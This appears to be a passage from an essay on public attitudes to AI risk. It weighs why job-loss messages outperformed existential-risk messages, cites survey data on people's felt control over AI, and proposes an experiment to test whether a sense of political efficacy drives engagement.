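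Their own results cast some doubt on mortality avoidance, the theory that reminders of death drive people away. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about existential risk, though both concern death on a large scale. When focus groups discussed children and AI, participants repeatedly brought up two teenagers who had killed themselves. A defender of the theory could reply that a stranger's suicide doesn't remind people of their own deaths, and that worries about world affairs at the time may have raised the scores of the weapons messages.

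Low credence is a simpler explanation for the ranking. Many people have seen a colleague lose a job, and far more people expect job losses than expect extinction. Low efficacy is another possible explanation, since people may think a petition could win age limits for chatbots but couldn't stop a superhuman machine. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the themes differed in how deadly, how likely and how preventable the harm seemed.

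Messages about jobs did best of all, even though people in the focus groups rarely connected the threat to their jobs with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Nearness explains this result better than efficacy does, because messages about jobs should have done worse if belief in a political remedy were what made a message compelling.

The researchers also say that *The Day After* mobilised the public, and suggest that it could do so because many people in 1983 remembered the destruction of the Second World War. The studies Fiske reviewed provide little support for the claim that the film mobilised people, since they found that it prompted few letters and changed no policy views.

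### Do people think they can do anything about AI?

Researchers need to know how much influence people think they have to test the low-efficacy account directly. Pew's 2025 survey comes close to measuring this. Only 13% of Americans felt they had a great deal or quite a bit of control over whether AI was used in their lives, while 57% felt they had little or none. 61% said they would like more control over how it was used, up 6 points in a year. But a person can feel unable to keep AI out of her job applications and still think that voters could force companies to make it safer, and the reverse is also possible.

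Even a good measure of political efficacy would not establish the direction of causation. As with the antinuclear activists of the 1980s, feeling influential might lead people to act, or joining an active group might make them feel influential. People who want an excuse not to act also have a reason to say they are powerless.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could give everyone the same warning about AI catastrophe, then show half of them, chosen at random, real evidence that pressure from citizens had changed a company's plans or a law. They could then offer everyone another article and a simple way to act. If people neglect the risk because they think they can't affect it, those shown the evidence should read and do more, even if both groups think catastrophe equally likely. People who stayed ignorant to keep an excuse for not helping should be more likely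 to skip the article, because it could now oblige them to help. Those who think the danger improbable should hardly respond to the evidence.

Evidence that citizens can reduce a risk would have to be convincing. The short efficacy message in the nuclear-era experiment may have had no reported effect because it was unconvincing. The victories over data centres are recent and easy to check, but they concern a harm that people can block locally. Researchers would need an example of citizens reducing a danger that no town could block on its own, such as the 1963 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons above ground.
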